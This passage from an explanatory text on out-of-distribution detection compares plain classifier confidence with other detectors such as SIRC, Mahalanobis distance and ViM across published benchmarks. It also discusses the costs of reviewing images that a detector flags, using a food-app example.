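S₁ can be the confidence, whose maximum S₁max is 1, though the table uses an entropy score instead. S₂ can be the negative length of the residual that ViM uses. The developer computes the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on ID images, then sets a to the mean minus three standard deviations and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

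For an image with a confidence of 0.9 and an average S₂, the exponential is 0.05 and the SIRC score is −0.105. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the exponential is 7.4 and the SIRC score drops to −0.84, which is lower than the −0.52 for an image with a confidence of 0.5 and an average S₂. S₂ matters mainly when it is unusually low, which is why SIRC accepts only slightly more mislabelled images than a threshold on confidence alone would. Its advantage on the near-OOD images is less than one percentage point.

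### How plain confidence compares

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors more broadly, on six image collections that included camera-trap pictures and tissue slides. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible shares of accepted images. This measure counts the classifier's own mistakes, so a detector can't score well just because its classifier makes many errors that are easy to catch. The table shows the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100; lower values are better.

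| Test images | Confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| With new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| With house numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The last three values are high partly because most of the images in those tests belong to no known class, so any label is wrong. Plain confidence, or its average over 50 randomly thinned versions of the network, was best or close to best throughout the study except on new classes. No other method did better over the full range of failures. The comparison included only two of the OOD detectors described earlier, maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance without normalised features, so a newer one might do better.

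Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error in how software computes confidence. 32-bit arithmetic rounds a confidence to exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 above the others. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the values, and no threshold can separate images that all score 1. Computing softmax with 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting wrong labels from 85.9% to 94.9%.

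Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers. They counted it as an error to reject an image that the classifier labelled correctly or to accept one that it labelled wrongly. They set the threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of errors, averaged over eight test sets, four with known classes and four without.

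| Detector | ResNet-50 | NASNet-Large | SENet-154 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 31.59% | 33.83% | 28.71% | 24.85% |
| Energy score | 39.60% | 62.34% | 36.70% | 22.27% |
| ReAct | 34.76% | 62.01% | 25.12% | 22.58% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.11% | 25.02% | 24.56% | 23.38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.22% | 26.78% | 24.79% | 24.27% |
| ViM | 46.66% | 28.28% | 23.81% | 23.85% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats confidence by a significant margin. Mahalanobis distance beats it by almost nine points on NASNet-Large, but each of the alternatives does much worse than confidence on at least one of the four classifiers. Confidence is therefore a sensible default for developers who can't run tests, though testing may reveal something better. The results also depend on the threshold. When it accepted 95% of those training images, ReAct beat confidence on the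 ResNet-50, at 20.92% compared with 22.14%.

The choice of which images count as ID can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On the same ResNet-50, confidence had an FPR95 27.5 percentage points higher than that of GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID. When only the correctly classified images counted, its FPR95 was 16.6 points lower than GradNorm's. Confidence is often low on misclassified images, so when these count as ID, the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of ID images, and more unfamiliar images pass.

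Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern in their 56 ResNet-50s. Confidence separates correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ID images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. Nearest neighbours has AUROCs of 89.1% and 84.0%. If a classifier with these values labels 75% of ID images correctly, the overall AUROC is 0.75 × 90.7% + 0.25 × 67.7% = 85.0% for confidence and 87.8% for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours would score higher on the usual test, even though confidence is slightly better at separating correctly classified images from OOD ones.

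Krumpl and colleagues want a detector to do well on both groups, since its scores would then reflect unfamiliarity and not just the chance of a mistake. Xia and Bouganis see no harm in confusing a misclassified image with an OOD one, because the system should reject both. They are right if the system treats every rejected image the same way. But a food app might offer its two best guesses for a salad it is unsure about and ask for another photograph after a selfie, so it would need to tell the two cases apart.

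### What happens to a flagged image

A system can respond to a flag by giving no answer, asking a person or switching to a safer procedure. The best response depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. The food app could ask the user whether the picture shows a dish. About 5% of users who photograph a dish would get an unnecessary question, but that is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of not estimating calories for selfies and other pictures without food.

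Paid reviewers are more expensive. At ten seconds per image, the 5,722 daily flags take about 16 hours, or the work of two full-time employees. They review 7.4 images for each unfamiliar one they find. The number rises to 15 with an FPR95 of 65%, and to 66 if only 0.1% of uploads are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 22.8%. Reviewing is worthwhile only if letting the classifier label an unfamiliar image costs more than that many reviews, though correcting any mislabelled dishes is a further benefit.

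If the reviewers can handle only 1,000 images a day, the developer can send them the 1,000 with the lowest scores. This keeps the workload constant when the scores drift, but the share of unfamiliar images that get reviewed then varies. On a day when 10,000 of 100,000 uploads are unfamiliar, at least 9,000 of the unfamiliar images would get a label without review.

In pathology, a false alarm takes up some of the time the software was meant to save the pathologist. In a moving car, there is no time for a person to review a flagged image, so the fallback has to be automatic. A person is also a weak safeguard if nothing keeps them attentive, as in the Tempe crash. Reviewers may stop looking carefully if they find that only one or two flags in a hundred are right.

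Reviewing flagged images also doesn't reveal the unfamiliar ones that the detector accepts. In the example with 100,000 images, the detector accepts 94,278, of which 228 are unfamiliar, so someone who checks a random 1,000 of the accepted images would find only two or three unfamiliar ones.
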